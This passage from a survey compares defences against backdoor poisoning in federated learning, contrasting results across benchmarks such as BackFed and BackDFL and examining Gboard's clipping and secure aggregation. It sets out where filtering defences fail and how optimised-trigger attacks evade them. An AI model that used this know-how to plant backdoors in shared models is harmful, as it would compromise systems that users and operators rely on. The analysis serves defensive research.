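|---|---|---|---|---|
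| None | – | – | 58.2% | 37.8% |
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% | 49.6% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% | 24.3% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 30.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 3.4% |
| FoolsGold | – | – | 86.5% | 22.6% |
| Robust learning rate | – | – | 11.3% | 23.4% |
| Whole-update clipping | – | – | 48.9% | 9.5% |

FLAME did worse than chance at identifying attackers. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 1.5 of the ten selected clients are malicious on average, so 15% of randomly flagged clients would be attackers. Of the clients FLAME flagged, 4.1% were. The two detection figures imply that it dropped about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest. That raises the attackers' share of the updates from 15% to about 23%, which probably explains why the full-trigger attack succeeded more often with FLAME than without any defence.

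Keeping six of ten clients is also the minimum that FLAME's rules allow. FLAME also kept the smallest permitted cluster in Abacha and colleagues' tests, but that cluster contained only honest clients.

Multi-Krum did well partly because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round. The full-trigger attack peaked at 100% against the robust learning rate before falling back, though this defence also looks good in the table. When there were no attackers, the robust learning rate reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 27.9%.

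The results for clipping agree with the mathematical analysis. When the attackers took part in only one round and greatly enlarged their updates, clipping cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0%. When they took part repeatedly and trained normally, it cut the success rate with the full trigger only from 58.2% to 48.9%. Without an attack, clipping lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

The ranking changed on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting. Against the full-trigger attack, DeepSight caught 93.7% of attackers, FLAME 69.4% and Multi-Krum 26.3%.

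Attacks that optimise the trigger were much harder to stop. The strongest, IBA, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 input against all the defences in the table except the robust learning rate, which reduced its average success rate to 60.8%. However, optimised triggers already succeeded on up to 60% of inputs before any client had poisoned the model, because they exploit patterns that the model naturally associates with the target class. Filtering updates cannot prevent the successes that don't depend on poisoning.

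### BackDFL: the same defences on even and uneven data

BackDFL directly compares IID data with α = 0.5. Bouchiha and colleagues connected each of 20 clients to ten others. Three clients were malicious and poisoned 25% of their data. Each client combined its own model with its neighbours' models using one of the 13 defences.

They tested Neurotoxin and two optimised-trigger attacks, A3FL and IBA, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The next table gives the average of their six results for each defence. Each result is for the honest client with the highest attack success rate, so it is higher than an average over clients would be. ABALANCE, their own variant, accepts a neighbour's model if its distance is below a threshold that adapts to the distances received.

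| Defence | IID | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 24% | 71% |
| Multi-metrics | 24% | 67% |
| FLAME | 28% | 44% |
| ABALANCE | 29% | 40% |
| UBAR | 30% | 43% |
| Whole-update clipping | 50% | 51% |
| Clipping and noise | 56% | 58% |

Multi-Krum and Multi-metrics were the best of these defences on IID data and the worst on non-IID data. Clipping's results hardly changed, but only because they were already weak on IID data. A small change between IID and non-IID data is therefore not enough reason to recommend a defence.

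Filtering was again sometimes worse than no defence. On non-IID GTSRB, the A3FL attack succeeded on 58.4% of inputs without a defence, 52.7% with clipping and 85.1% with Multi-Krum. ABALANCE reduced A3FL's success rate to 7.4%, but no defence, including ABALANCE, kept the IBA attack's success rate below 67% on CIFAR-10, even with IID data.

In a separate test on GTSRB, Bouchiha and colleagues varied α between 0.3 and 1.0 under A3FL. Clipping performed clearly worse as the data became more uneven, while FLAME's rate stayed between 3% and 6%. The averages above did not show this decline for clipping. In the main experiment, FLAME's rate was 36.4% for the same attack and dataset at α = 0.5. The large difference suggests that other details of the attack, such as how long it lasts, can matter more than α.

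The percentages from tests without a central server do not carry over to networks that have one. Without a server, each client exchanges models only with its neighbours, and a backdoor that one client accepts can spread through that client's model to others. Bouchiha and colleagues ran the same Neurotoxin attack with and without a central server on movement data from smartphones. With a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME held the attack's success rate to between 16% and 21%, and the backdoor disappeared after the attackers stopped. Without one, both defences did worse, and three others failed almost completely.

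The direction of the change from IID to non-IID data is more likely to carry over, because in both systems the change comes from honest models becoming less alike. A loss of the honest majority cannot explain the failures, since the network has only three attackers and so at most three of a client's ten neighbours could be malicious.

### The same defence, opposite results

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), who designed FLShield, reported that it stopped several kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues count it among the better defences, but Abacha and colleagues found that it barely worked.

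| | Ye and colleagues | Abacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100, with 25 selected | 20, all selected |
| Malicious clients | 30% | 20% |
| Poisoned data at malicious clients | 20% | 30% |
| Training passes, honest and malicious | 3 and 3 | 2 and 5 |
| Attack | split trigger | full trigger, split trigger and Neurotoxin |
| Result at α = 0.5 | attack success below 20% | 99.7%, 28.6% and 99.6% |

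The choice of attack explains part of the conflict. For the split trigger, the only attack in both studies, the results are below 20% and 28.6%, a much smaller gap than when the 76% average is used. But in Abacha and colleagues' tests, this attack reached only 46.4% without a defence, and FLShield caught just 12.5% of the attackers. FLShield did not detect attackers reliably under any of the three attacks.

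FLShield also failed on IID CIFAR-10 in Abacha and colleagues' tests, so non-IID data cannot be the reason for its failure. The split trigger succeeded on 34.6% of inputs with FLShield and 21.2% without it. Ye and colleagues found that heavier poisoning and longer training by the attackers made FLShield more effective, so these differences do not explain the failure. The smaller share of malicious clients should also have helped FLShield.

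Possible causes still include the number of participants who check the models, how the server combines their reports and the rule for how many clients to reject. In Abacha and colleagues' full-trigger test, FLShield flagged about two clients per round, although four were malicious. Their implementation caught 99% of full-trigger attackers on Fashion-MNIST, so it is not simply broken. Both groups have published their code, so swapping the two versions of FLShield while keeping everything else fixed could show how much the results depend on the implementation.

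FLAME's results conflict as well. It worked on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 in Ye and colleagues' study but failed at the same α in BackFed. Both studies used 100 clients and the same type of network, but Ye and colleagues had an average of 7.5 attackers among 25 selected clients, while BackFed had one among ten. BackFed also began the attack after the model had converged, when honest updates mostly reflect what is particular to each client and so may no longer form a clear group. BackFed acknowledges that FLAME's clustering may also be sensitive to its settings, and that poor tuning could make it reject honest clients.

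The gap is even wider for FLTrust. Lyu and colleagues found that it held the split-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 to a success rate of 8.7% at α = 0.3, while Ye and colleagues report more than 92%. Heavier poisoning is an unlikely explanation, because FLTrust failed at every poisoning level Ye and colleagues tried. Lyu and colleagues also used a larger network, which should have made the attack harder to stop. They had fewer attackers, about two among ten selected clients, but the server's clean examples, on which FLTrust depends, may matter more.

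### Is detection before aggregation hopeless?

Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting malicious clients before aggregation cannot reliably protect federated learning. They expect better measurements or clustering to help only marginally. They give three reasons. Uneven data can change an update more than the backdoor does. Each update reflects only a few passes of training, so it carries little evidence. A single missed malicious update contaminates the global model, which makes later attacks harder to detect.

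They still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where data are only mildly uneven. For other cases they suggest personalised federated learning, in which clients either share only part of the model, as in FL-PLAS, or train the global model further on their own data.

The experiments show convincingly that each of the nine defences fails in some realistic setting. They are weaker evidence about defences with a different structure. None of the nine reconsiders flagged clients in the way that FedDLAD and FedSurrogate do, and Ye and colleagues deliberately left out methods that repair the model after aggregation. Designers of second checks could make several replies:

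- **Recovering honest clients.** A second check could readmit honest clients that a strict first filter such as FLAME's rejects, which would preserve more useful data.
- **Limiting the damage.** A defence does not need to identify every attacker if it also weakens the updates it accepts. FedDLAD reverses outlying values, and FedSurrogate gives doubtful clients less weight.
- **Using other evidence.** FedSurrogate's second check uses a score accumulated over many rounds, which may reveal attackers that look normal in any one round.
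- **Adding a repair step.** By the standard of Fenaux and colleagues, their combinations of filtering and retraining withstood eight malicious clients out of 20 at α = 0.5, whereas between one and four were enough to defeat single defences.

The evidence supports these replies only at moderate skew. The published tests of FedDLAD, FedSurrogate and Fenaux and colleagues' combinations on non-IID data use α = 0.5 or higher. In Ye and colleagues' study, FLAME on its own also worked in that range. A test at α = 0.1, with 20% poisoned data and equal training for all clients, would be much more informative.

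One reason for doubt is that FLDetector already uses evidence from earlier rounds and still failed at α = 0.1. In BackDFL, the UBAR defence filters models by distance and then by their loss on the client's own data. Bouchiha and colleagues found that this second filter gave little benefit, because backdoored models perform well on clean data. But the filter only removes more models, so we can infer little from this result about readmitting honest clients.

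### Clipping, noise and secure aggregation in Google's keyboard

All these experiments assume that someone can examine individual updates. In practice, an operator may make that impossible to protect users' privacy. For example, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's keyboard combines federated learning with differential privacy and secure aggregation.

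*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives details of more than twenty models that predict or rank words. Each phone trains the model, clips its update to a bound C as a whole rather than layer by layer, and sends it to the server. The server adds random noise when it updates the global model. For British English, the team settled on C = 5 with at least 6,500 phones per round.

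The team also tried adjusting the bound during training to follow the median update length. This helped them find a suitable value, but a fixed bound gave similar or slightly better accuracy and was more reliable. With the adaptive bound, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

If every phone obeys the clipping rule, one phone can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008, per round. The noise multiplier of 7 makes the noise in any one direction roughly as large as the most that seven phones together could move the average. This could mask the effect of a few attackers in a single round, but not that of a coordinated group of several hundred. Google chose these settings to balance privacy and accuracy, not to stop backdoors.

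The clipping also takes place on the phone, so an attacker who controls the phone's software could skip it. The limit on malicious influence holds only if the server clips the updates again or verifies their length.

Such checks are harder under **secure aggregation**, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of many updates without seeing any individual update. Xu and colleagues at Google used it for two of the models and say that one of its purposes is to prevent the inspection of individual updates. The server then cannot measure distances between clients, cluster them, examine their layers or readmit a flagged client. By contrast, Dao and colleagues explicitly assume in their benchmark that the server can read every update.

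Some defences still work when the server sees only the sum of the updates. The server can add noise to the global model or retrain it on clean data, and clients can keep part of the model private, as in FL-PLAS. Zhang and colleagues expect trusted execution environments, hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator, to play a larger role. In principle, such hardware could also run a defence that inspects updates without revealing them to the operator.

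Even without secure aggregation, comparing updates in pairs would be difficult, because 6,500 updates form about 21 million pairs. Records of each phone's past behaviour would also build up slowly. In one Spanish model, for example, at least 313 rounds passed between a phone's appearances.

A non-exhaustive search of Google's published accounts of Gboard found no report of a defence that inspects individual updates. The search did not cover other companies' systems, and an operator might not disclose such a defence.
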